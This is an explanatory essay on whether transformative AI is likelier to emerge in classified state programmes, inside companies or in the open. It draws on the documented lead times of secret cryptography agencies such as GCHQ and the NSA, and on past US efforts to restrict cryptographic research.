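# Will transformative AI emerge in secret state programmes or in open communities? Evidence from cryptography and other dual-use fields

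## What would it mean for AI to emerge in secret or in the open?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy, science or military power would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. No AI system has had an effect of that size, and researchers disagree about when one will and where it will first emerge. A government might build it in a classified laboratory, a company might keep it for its own use, or researchers might publish it for anyone to copy. Where it emerges determines who can use it first and whether outsiders can check it.

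The same question has come up in cryptography, nuclear physics, optics, aircraft design and biology, where governments secretly researched problems that open researchers were also working on. Historians can now compare when the two groups made some of their discoveries.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and gave three ways a system could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that transforms the world. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could be a surveillance tool or weapon advanced enough to drive a change on that scale. None of these requires a mind like a human's, and the last does not require broad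 ability, so a specialised system in a defence laboratory could count. The bar is still very high. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

Since nobody can yet study transformative AI directly, most of the evidence concerns frontier models. These are AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Lawmakers need a firmer definition. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training, which indicates little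 about what a model can do.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what they can hide

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number, or "weight", and training adjusts these weights until the network does its task well. The finished weights and the network's design make up the model, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

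To produce that file, a developer needs ideas, data, computing power and staff. The ideas are the network's design and the method for training it. The data are a vast number of examples, mostly from the internet, which workers collect, clean and filter. In the first and most expensive stage of training, the model runs through these examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. In a second stage, which needs less computing and more labour, developers refine the model with chosen examples and feedback on its answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

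Data and model weights are much easier to hide than computing power. A developer can keep data and weights on its own machines and not disclose what they contain, but a hall with a hundred thousand chips needs suppliers, a building and a great deal of electricity. Staff are somewhere in between, because an organisation can stop them from publishing, but colleagues elsewhere may notice the silence, and staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

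Those people take their ideas with them. Bergal's intuition in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) was that the large AI organisations of the time could not keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded thief, and that they had a reason to stay open anyway, because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. The second claim has held up poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the public and policymakers now know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

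A model's capabilities can also leak through its use. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot push the frontier forward, because the student needs an existing teacher, but it does let others catch up. A company that sells access to its model therefore lets others copy some of its capabilities, even if it keeps the weights secret. A laboratory that gives outsiders no access to its model avoids this problem.

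### Four settings

The choice between "secret" and "open" is too coarse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the split between open-source and closed-source release a false dichotomy, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. Such scales classify models by what a user can do with them. They are less useful for asking who will build transformative AI first, because a spy agency's secret model and a company's unreleased one both count as "fully closed". Separating these two cases gives four settings.

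A classified state programme is research that a government runs or directs under rules that bar outsiders from learning its methods, its results or even that it exists. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets these rules. The most sensitive work goes into "special access programs", which only a handful of senior officials may create and which few people may enter.

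Company-internal capability is a model or method that a private developer has but has not released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, expect the most advanced systems to exist first in this form. They reason that AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and costliest workers, so its best model is worth most when it does their work, and each improvement then helps to produce the next. A company that is ahead may come to prefer this to selling access, and may never release some systems. This is a forecast, and the group concedes that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes governments as generally lacking basic visibility into this use too. To outsiders, a company laboratory can therefore be about as opaque as a classified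 one, though trade secrecy and contracts, rather than government classification, keep its work hidden.

Under restricted release, chosen outsiders such as auditors, security firms or government agencies get access, but the public does not. For example, a US order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to certain models before "other trusted partners" receive them (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

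Open release means that anyone can read the methods or download the model. A commercial chatbot is harder to classify because anyone can subscribe and see what the model does, but the company keeps the weights and training recipe secret. Classifying such systems requires asking which parts are secret.

### What exactly is secret?

An organisation can conceal that a project exists, what its system can do, how the system works, and the system's weights. In practice, organisations conceal some of these and not others, and the combinations below matter most.

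| What outsiders know | What stays secret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Existence, capability, method, weights | Under the Obama administration's order, a US agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, if their existence is itself classified |
| Existence | Capability, method, weights | A company says that its next model is in training and publishes no results |
| Existence, capability | Method, weights | In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
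| Existence, capability, method | Weights | Google's Flamingo, whose design its makers described in a paper, but which outsiders cannot use |
| Existence, capability, weights | Part of the method | Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, without the code that trained them |
| Everything | Nothing | BLOOM, from the BigScience project, with weights, data and code all available |

The consequences of a leak depend on which of these secrets gets out. Rivals who learn that a thing is possible gain no technical detail, but they know that the effort is worthwhile. The method is very useful to a rival with chips and money and almost useless to anyone else. A thief with modest means who steals the weights can run the model at once and remove its safeguards, but does not learn how to build the next one. The owner cannot recall the weights once people have stored copies, and taking the file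 off hosting sites then stops only casual users. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### Classification and export control

Governments have two main legal tools for keeping knowledge in, and they work on different people.

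The US government classifies its own secrets by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A person needs official clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a work-related "need-to-know" to see any of this information. The list of subjects that officials may classify explicitly includes cryptology. It also includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, a broad category that could cover AI.

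Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order therefore doesn't cover an AI model that a company trains with its own money until the government pays for the work or takes control of it. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

Official secrets are also supposed to expire, by default after 10 years and usually after no more than 25. There are exemptions for information such as the identity of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not end classification, so officials must go on treating a document as secret even after newspapers have printed it.

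Export control applies to private companies and individuals, who need a government licence before they transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The American lists include weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Deemed exports*). If model weights were on the control list, an engineer in San Francisco could need the same licence to give them to a colleague on a work visa as to send them to that colleague's home country. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to sharing with naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

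Publication mostly ends this kind of control. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restriction generally falls outside American export rules. The government therefore has the most control over what a developer has not yet released, and the developer can permanently end that control by publishing.

The law is less clear when a foreigner only uses a model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order stretched the law. Users receive only answers, not the weights, design or code, so it is hard to say what technology the company has released. The government's best reply is probably that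 a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a method called distillation. The essay counters that the definition of a deemed export already excludes compiled software, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The essay's reading of the existing rules seems better, but those rules were written before anyone could copy a model's capabilities by asking it questions.

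### Lead time, and how capability crosses over

Lead time is how long one group has a result before another group develops or copies it. Advanced open-weight models, for example, tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Figures like that compare models that outsiders can test. If a company starts using a better model internally in spring and releases it in autumn, its true lead is half a year longer than the public comparison suggests. Classified work is even harder to compare, because outsiders cannot date a result until it becomes public. All the historical cases eventually became public, and we cannot tell how typical they are of work that is still secret.

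Capability can move from the open into the classified world when a state's officials read the published papers, hire the people who wrote them, or buy the product. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that sells to a state can usually go on selling to others. A state could also seize a capability by taking over a developer or folding it into a government project, and the open line of work may then stop. Stix and colleagues mention seizure but set it aside, noting that most of their worries about internal use would remain.

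The official way for secret work to become public is declassification. The agency that classified the information can declassify it, as can the president, and any US citizen or permanent resident can request a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes these procedures. Secret work also gets out when insiders leak it or outsiders steal it. Sometimes open researchers make the same discovery independently, perhaps without ever learning that someone had made it before them.

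Neither physical security nor staff loyalty can prevent the last route, independent rediscovery, but it works only for ideas. Two laboratories that discover the same training method will still produce different weights, though the resulting models may be equally capable. The original weights can become public only if somebody releases, leaks or steals them.

### Why compare AI with cryptography?

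Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the closest historical match for most of this. Its products are mathematics and software, so a new cipher needs no rare metal or special factory, and once written down it can be copied almost for free, like a file of model weights. Because spies, banks and shops all want cryptography, a secret community grew up around agencies such as the American NSA and the British GCHQ, and an open one grew up in universities and companies. The two communities made some of the same discoveries years apart. Governments have declassified part of the secret work, so researchers can measure the lead time in a few cases, which is rare.

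AI needs far more capital than early cryptography did, which seriously weakens the comparison. A good mathematician could make a major discovery in cryptography with little money, so almost anyone with the talent could rediscover a secret method. A frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and an enormous stock of chips, so a group that works out the secret method may still be unable to use it. Leads in AI should therefore last longer than the cryptographic record suggests, except where distillation or theft lets a rival avoid the expense. The scale of spending should also make a secret programme harder to conceal. Nuclear physics, with its reactors and enrichment plants, is a better guide on both points, although a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied as a file.

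## How far ahead of open researchers were the secret code agencies?

In the cases historians can date, the secret agencies were between zero and about 16 years ahead, and most of their leads were shorter than seven years. Dating a lead requires one document showing when an agency had a result and another showing when someone outside had it, and both exist for only a handful of discoveries. The best documented of these is public-key cryptography, which now protects most payments on the internet.

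### Sending a secret without sharing one first

A cipher scrambles a message under the control of a key, which is a secret number or setting. Until the 1970s the recipient needed the same key as the sender, so somebody had to carry it from one to the other beforehand. This was difficult for armed forces that used vast numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British communications, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought the burden unavoidable. It seemed that the recipient had to know something an eavesdropper didn't, or the eavesdropper could read the message too.

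Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. The noise masks the speaker's voice for anyone tapping the wire, but the receiver can subtract it because he made it. The receiver and speaker share no secret, and the receiver's only advantage over the eavesdropper is that he takes part in the encryption.

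One night in bed Ellis wondered whether the same could work for ordinary enciphered messages, and he had a proof within minutes. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, set it out with three look-up tables, all of which the eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table, whose entries are in random order, and sends the entry, x. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back that entry, z. The recipient then looks up k and z in the third table and finds the message. The eavesdropper sees x and z but can find k only by searching through the first table. If the numbers are 100 binary digits long, that table has about 10^30 entries.

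Ellis pointed out that nobody could build such tables. He had shown that such a system was possible in principle, but all attempts to find a practical one had failed.

### From a proof to working methods

Almost four years later, the GCHQ mathematician Clifford Cocks described a practical method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). It relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but recovering the primes from the product takes extremely long. The example below uses tiny numbers to make the method easier to follow. In it, "mod 35" means the remainder after division by 35.

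1. The recipient picks two primes, p = 5 and q = 7, and keeps them secret. He sends out their product, n = 35, which anybody may see.
2. The sender wants to send the number 3. She raises it to the power n and keeps the remainder: 3^35 mod 35 = 12. She sends 12.
3. The recipient looks for a number that, multiplied by p, leaves remainder 1 on division by q − 1 = 6. That number is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. He also looks for a number that, multiplied by q, leaves remainder 1 on division by p − 1 = 4. That number is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 = 5 × 4 + 1.
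4. He uses these two numbers as powers: 12^5 mod 7 = 3, and 12^3 mod 5 = 3.
5. Only one number from 0 to 34 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and also on division by 5. It is 3, the message.

The fourth step works because the powers of a number, divided by a prime q, leave remainders that repeat every q − 1 steps. The recipient has in effect raised 3 to the power 35 × 5 = 175. Since 175 is one more than a multiple of 6, the remainder on division by 7 is the same as for 3 to the power 1. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 12 cannot do any of this without first splitting 35 into 5 and 7. That is trivial here, but by Cocks's estimate the work of splitting n grew roughly with its fourth root, so a 200-digit n would have required something like 10^50 steps. (Mathematicians have since found faster methods, and users have moved to larger numbers.)

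In RSA, the open version of this method, the recipient publishes a second number, e, and the sender raises the message to the power e instead of n. With e = 5, the message 3 becomes 3^5 mod 35 = 33. Cocks's scheme is RSA with e equal to n. Ellis considered the differences superficial, although encryption takes less computation with a small e.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender and the recipient each scramble the message by raising it to a power of their own, then take turns removing their scrambling, so the message has to be sent three times. This is like sending a box with one padlock, getting it back with two, and removing your own before sending it again.

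His later method, described in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), was much neater. Both sides start from a public number x. One raises it to a secret power a, the other to a secret power b, and they exchange the results. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, so both get x^(ab), which they can use as a key. For example, if x is 2 and both sides keep only the remainders after dividing by 11, secret powers of 3 and 9 give 8 and 6 to exchange, and both sides arrive at 7.

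Williamson admitted that he had come to doubt "the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he had no proof that an interceptor couldn't find a short cut. He also guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree a key of 1,600 bits (binary digits). GCHQ therefore had the mathematics well before it had a convenient product. Ellis's history deliberately leaves out any applications, so outsiders can't say whether or when the agency first used the idea in the field.

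### The same ideas in the open

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the same idea independently in 1974. In his scheme, one person sends out, say, a million puzzles, each of which hides a different key. The other person solves one at random and announces the serial number found inside it. Both now know which key to use, while an eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find it. A computer journal rejected the idea, and it was not published until 1978.

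Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the general idea of public-key encryption, without a working method, at a conference in June 1976. Their paper *New Directions in Cryptography*, published that November, described the same key exchange as Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA in a memo in April 1977.

Ellis was therefore nearly five years ahead of Merkle and almost six and a half ahead of Diffie and Hellman. Cocks was ahead of RSA by three years and four months. Williamson's lead is less certain. He wrote up the key exchange on 10 August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman had presented the general idea and in about the month when they found the method themselves, so he had hardly any documented lead. Ellis insisted that Williamson thought of it much earlier than he wrote it down, which could extend the lead to two years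 or so.

GCHQ made all this public only in December 1997, and a claim to have been first invites some suspicion when it comes 20 years late. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed the claims. According to the newspaper article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie himself accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel. An internal American document from the time is better evidence than either, because its writer had no reason to invent a British discovery. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, quotes this memo of 15 October 1976, in which Andrew Arenth of the NSA assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work. Arenth referred to Williamson's Top Secret paper of 1974 and concluded that non-secret encryption was no longer secret.

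In some respects the open researchers went further. Diffie and Hellman also introduced digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, and Ellis mentions no GCHQ counterpart in his history. Merkle and Hellman then built a public-key system on the "knapsack problem", which involves finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated this system, though it turned out to be weak.

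### Two attacks on DES

The longest lead on record was in a method of breaking ciphers, which both the NSA and IBM knew before open researchers did. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. DES scrambles each 64-bit block of data in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

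An attacker who follows a single message through these rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead tracks the difference between two messages. DES mixes in the key by flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so this step leaves the difference between them unchanged, whatever the key is.

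The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. In the first S-box, for example, two inputs that differ in the pattern 110100 can produce only eight of the 16 possible output differences, and one of those eight comes from a quarter of such pairs (Coppersmith, 1994, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*). The attacker can therefore predict a likely chain of differences through the rounds. He gets the target machine to encrypt a huge number of message pairs with the right starting difference, picks out the pairs whose ciphertexts differ as predicted, and works back from them to bits of the key.

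Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, disclosed that the team knew this method by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret, because publishing them would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries by revealing a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Open researchers found differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against a Japanese cipher, FEAL, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, then turned it into a general technique. They broke an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes and could break any version of up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Against the full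 16 rounds, their first attack took 2^58 steps, more than the 2^56 needed to try every key. By 1992 their attack needed only about 2^47 messages, but the attacker has to get the target machine to encrypt all of them, more than 10^15 bytes of text.

Biham and Shamir also found that IBM had chosen the S-boxes well. With the same eight in a different order, an attack on the full cipher could take as few as 2^46 steps. Random S-boxes made the cipher very easy to break, and changing even a single entry could weaken it. Four years before Coppersmith said that the designers had known about the attack, a close reader of their paper could have guessed it.

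The lead was about 16 years, or 14 if one counts only up to when Biham and Shamir started work. It is less clear whether IBM or the NSA held it. The Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* gives the journalist Steven Levy's version, in which IBM's researchers discovered the attack in 1974 and the NSA then asked them to keep it secret. If the NSA already knew of the attack, its lead was longer than 16 years by an unknown amount. Either way, a private company helped keep the secret for well over a decade.

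Linear cryptanalysis, the next major attack on DES, shows no such lead. In *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, first presented in 1993, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric looked for small statistical biases in the cipher (Matsui, 1994). In the fifth S-box, for instance, one of the input bits ought to match the parity of the four output bits (whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s) for about 32 of the 64 possible inputs, but it matches for only 12. By chaining such biases through the rounds, Matsui obtained an equation linking bits of the message, the ciphertext and the key that holds very slightly more or less than half the time. Given enough messages with their ciphertexts, counting how often it holds reveals bits of the key. The attacker doesn't need to choose the messages, which makes the method more practical than differential cryptanalysis.

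Matsui's talk *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis* (2018) describes the first experimental break of full DES, in the summer of 1993. It took 12 workstations 50 days and used 2^43 (nearly nine trillion) messages.

IBM does not seem to have anticipated linear attacks. One of its design rules helped against them, but Coppersmith wrote that a stronger version would have helped more and that, as far as he could remember, the team hadn't used that version. Matsui later tested all 40,320 possible orders of the eight S-boxes and found that 85% of them resist linear attack better than the order in DES. Many of those orders are no weaker against differential attack, so the designers could have had the extra protection without a trade-off, and Matsui called them unlucky.

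That is good evidence about IBM but weaker evidence about the NSA, which could have known of the attack and let IBM go ahead. A code-breaking agency might prefer other people's ciphers to have a weakness that only it could use. But open researchers also had a clue from 1985, when Shamir published the odd behaviour of the fifth S-box, and they took another eight years to build an attack on it.

### Two hash functions

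By the 1990s the NSA was designing public standards, and one of them, the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which became a US standard in May 1993, contained a mistake. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which people sign in place of the whole file. A forger who finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. SHA produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts.

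In April 1994 the government's standards institute, NIST, announced a correction to the formula. The NSA researchers who had developed it had found a flaw during a continuing evaluation. NIST called the flaw minor and did not explain what it was. The repaired version, SHA-1, took effect in October 1995, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995). In *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), Schneier counted one extra line of assembly code in the repair and thought the need for a correction revealed something about the NSA.

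In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), Chabaud and Joux explained why that line mattered. SHA first expands each piece of a file from 16 words of 32 bits to 80 words. In the original version, each bit of a new word depended only on the bits in the same position in four earlier words, so an attacker could study each bit position separately. A computer could check all 65,536 possible starting patterns for one position, and 128 of them suited the attack. The NSA's extra line shifts every new word along by one place, which mixes the positions together. Chabaud and Joux's attack finds a collision in the original SHA in about 2^61 steps, but against SHA-1 it did no better than brute force.

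Counting from NIST's announcement, the NSA was about four years ahead of Chabaud and Joux, and about three ahead of the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang, who found a similar attack in 1997. Both figures are imperfect measures of its lead, because the NSA has not published its attack, which may have been different or better, and because the published correction showed outsiders exactly where to look. Chabaud and Joux were open researchers in the sense that they published, but they were not entirely outsiders, because they worked at a laboratory of the French defence ministry.

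In 2005 Wang and colleagues published an attack on SHA-1 that would take an estimated 2^69 steps. It is not publicly known whether the NSA knew of that weakness when it repaired SHA-0 to produce SHA-1.

Attacks on MD5, an older hash function, show some of what an intelligence service could do with this kind of mathematics. Wang's group published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how to make two files collide even when they begin with different contents chosen by the attacker. In December 2008 a larger team used this method to forge a certificate that could have let it impersonate almost any secure website.

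Then, in 2012, security companies discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a forged Microsoft certificate that relied on an MD5 collision. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had jointly built Flame. Stevens analysed the certificate and found that its makers had used a variant of the collision attack unknown to open researchers, instead of his published method. Developing that variant required first-rate cryptanalysts.

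The forged certificate dates from February 2010, more than a year after the public demonstration. So Flame proves that a state had equal skill, and perhaps a separate line of research, but it doesn't prove that the state was ahead of open researchers. Flame's makers may have had their method before 2007, or they may have read the open papers and improved on them.

### The leaked quantum budget

A large enough quantum computer could factor the big numbers on which RSA depends, so the NSA would have a strong reason to build one first. In January 2014 the Washington Post published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described the agency's efforts, which were part of a $79.7 million research programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets". One aim for 2013 was complete control of two quantum bits in a semiconductor, while breaking RSA would take thousands of reliable quantum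 bits. University laboratories were working on a similar scale, and the Post concluded that the NSA appeared to be no closer to success than they were.

These documents are the evidence in this field least open to the charge that an agency chose what to reveal. They cover only one programme at one moment, and a still more secret project might not appear in them. But an agency has reason to mention its successes in a budget request to Congress.

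### Is the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead?

People who have worked in cryptography sometimes say that the NSA is 20 to 30 years ahead of public research, and that its mathematicians mostly ignore academic work because it is so far behind. The cases with known dates are listed below.

| Result | Secret side | Open side | Lead of the secret side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, 1974 (in print 1978); Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly 5 to 6½ years |
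| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written August 1976, perhaps conceived in 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Almost none, or about 2 years |
| Knapsack encryption | Not anticipated | Merkle and Hellman, 1977 | None; the open side was first |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM by 1974, with the NSA's knowledge | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |
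| Linear cryptanalysis | No sign of it in DES | Matsui, 1993 | None visible |
| Flaw in the original SHA | NSA by April 1994 | Wang, 1997; Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | 3 to 4 years |
| MD5 collisions with chosen beginnings | Flame, by February 2010 | Stevens and colleagues, 2007 | None visible, though the method was new |
| Quantum code-breaking | NSA budget for 2013 | University laboratories | None visible |

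None of these leads reaches 20 years. The popular figure may come from confusing how long the agencies kept their secrets with how long they were ahead. GCHQ kept Cocks's note secret for 24 years and Ellis's proof for almost 28, and IBM's designers were silent about differential cryptanalysis for about 20. The secrecy continued long after the lead had ended. In 1982, when public-key cryptography was already in the journals, Diffie asked Ellis how he had come to invent it, and Ellis would not admit that he had, by his own account in a classified memo that Bomgardner quotes.

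The agencies also followed academic work in the 1970s. Arenth's damage assessment came only four months after Diffie and Hellman's conference talk. In August 1976, Williamson wrote a note recommending the open literature on how hard it is to compute functions, and he regretted that he lacked the background to understand one of the papers.

The SHA episode is probably the best single argument against a general lead of decades. In May 1993 the NSA's designers published a hash function with a flaw that outsiders could find within about five years. If the designers had been 20 years ahead in the theory of hash functions, they would have caught it before publication. It is hard to see why they would have announced the flaw and repaired it a year later if they had planted it on purpose.

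But the table is a biased sample, because a discovery gets into it only if an agency released it, somebody leaked it or outsiders found it too. Ellis wrote that agencies normally allow disclosure only once it is clear that continued secrecy brings no further benefit, which in practice means after the open world has caught up. Discoveries with very long leads are therefore the most likely to be missing. If an agency made ten discoveries in 1990, and outsiders needed five years to match half of them and will need 40 years to match the rest, the true average lead is 22.5 years. A historian working in 2026 would see only the five already matched and report an average of five years.

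The evidence is also biased towards overstating the agencies' lead. Agencies gain little from publishing ideas they missed, so Ellis's admission about the knapsack system is unusual, but they do gain from stories in which they came first. In 2016 GCHQ published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany its director's speech at MIT about backdoors into encryption, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Outsiders know about the gap on linear cryptanalysis only because DES is public and Matsui could test the attack on it. If the NSA has learned other important attacks from conference papers, outsiders cannot count them.

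The leads in the table also seem to shrink, from 16 years in the 1970s to nothing in the 2010s. Some of that shrinkage may be real, but the method would show it even if leads had stayed the same. If the NSA made a discovery in 2010 and is 20 years ahead with it, nobody outside will know before 2030. Secrets from the 1970s to the 1990s have had more time to emerge, and a fair estimate for that period is a typical lead of three to seven years, with an occasional one of 15 or more. The record since then supports hardly any estimate.

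Even an insider with every clearance would struggle to estimate the agencies' lead, because he can't see what open researchers are about to publish. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to turn their concept into a working method, and about a month later they had one. Three years later, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned colleagues that outsiders would keep discovering ideas that had belonged to the agency alone, a claim he qualified with "as we suppose".

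## Could governments stop cryptography from spreading?

The US government could not stop cryptographic ideas from spreading, but it delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years. Between 1977 and 2000 it tried secrecy orders on patents, review of research papers, export licences and a chip that would let the police listen in. Other countries had similar export rules, but the American controls mattered most because American companies sold most of the world's software.

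The NSA had two fears about open research, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and replace them, and outsiders might publish the principles behind American ciphers, which would help foreign code-breakers. Long-lived equipment made the second fear worse. Wallerstein reported in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that some American cipher machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on others meant to last until 2030.

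### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers on public-key cryptography. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under arms export rules, and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters for the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

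Hellman was due to present new work with two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at a conference that October. He had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute in Stanford Magazine. Stanford's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend than a student. So Hellman gave the talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

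A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, so his letter is poor evidence of what the NSA wanted. But it shows how little researchers knew about what the law allowed.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a stronger tool. If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. Breaking the order could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office issued 243 such orders in fiscal year 1979, and all but 43 covered applications that already carried classification markings.

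George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for a cipher device. His department had been sending his technical report to anyone who asked, and the order required him to name the people who had it. He worried about having to prove that he hadn't leaked it. Newspapers took up the case, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

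Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in the open literature. He added that if Davida had simply published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". He meant this as a defence of the NSA, but it exposed the law's main weakness, which was that only people who wanted a patent had to show the government their work first.

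Inman himself decided to impose the second order, on a cheap voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and two partners. A reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes the agency's internal history of the case. The NSA's research and communications-security staff both opposed the order, and one of their senior officials argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The code-breaking staff wanted the order, and Inman sided with them. The Patent Office lifted it that October, after protests. Inman later complained that the inventors' publicists were using his order to advertise the device, as a sign that it was worth buying.

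After these two cases, Inman required a board of senior staff to approve any new secrecy order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Control through research money

The NSA also tried to influence which research got funded. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked for a law granting such control two years earlier and found none. The NSF agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment, but refused to accept secret objections.

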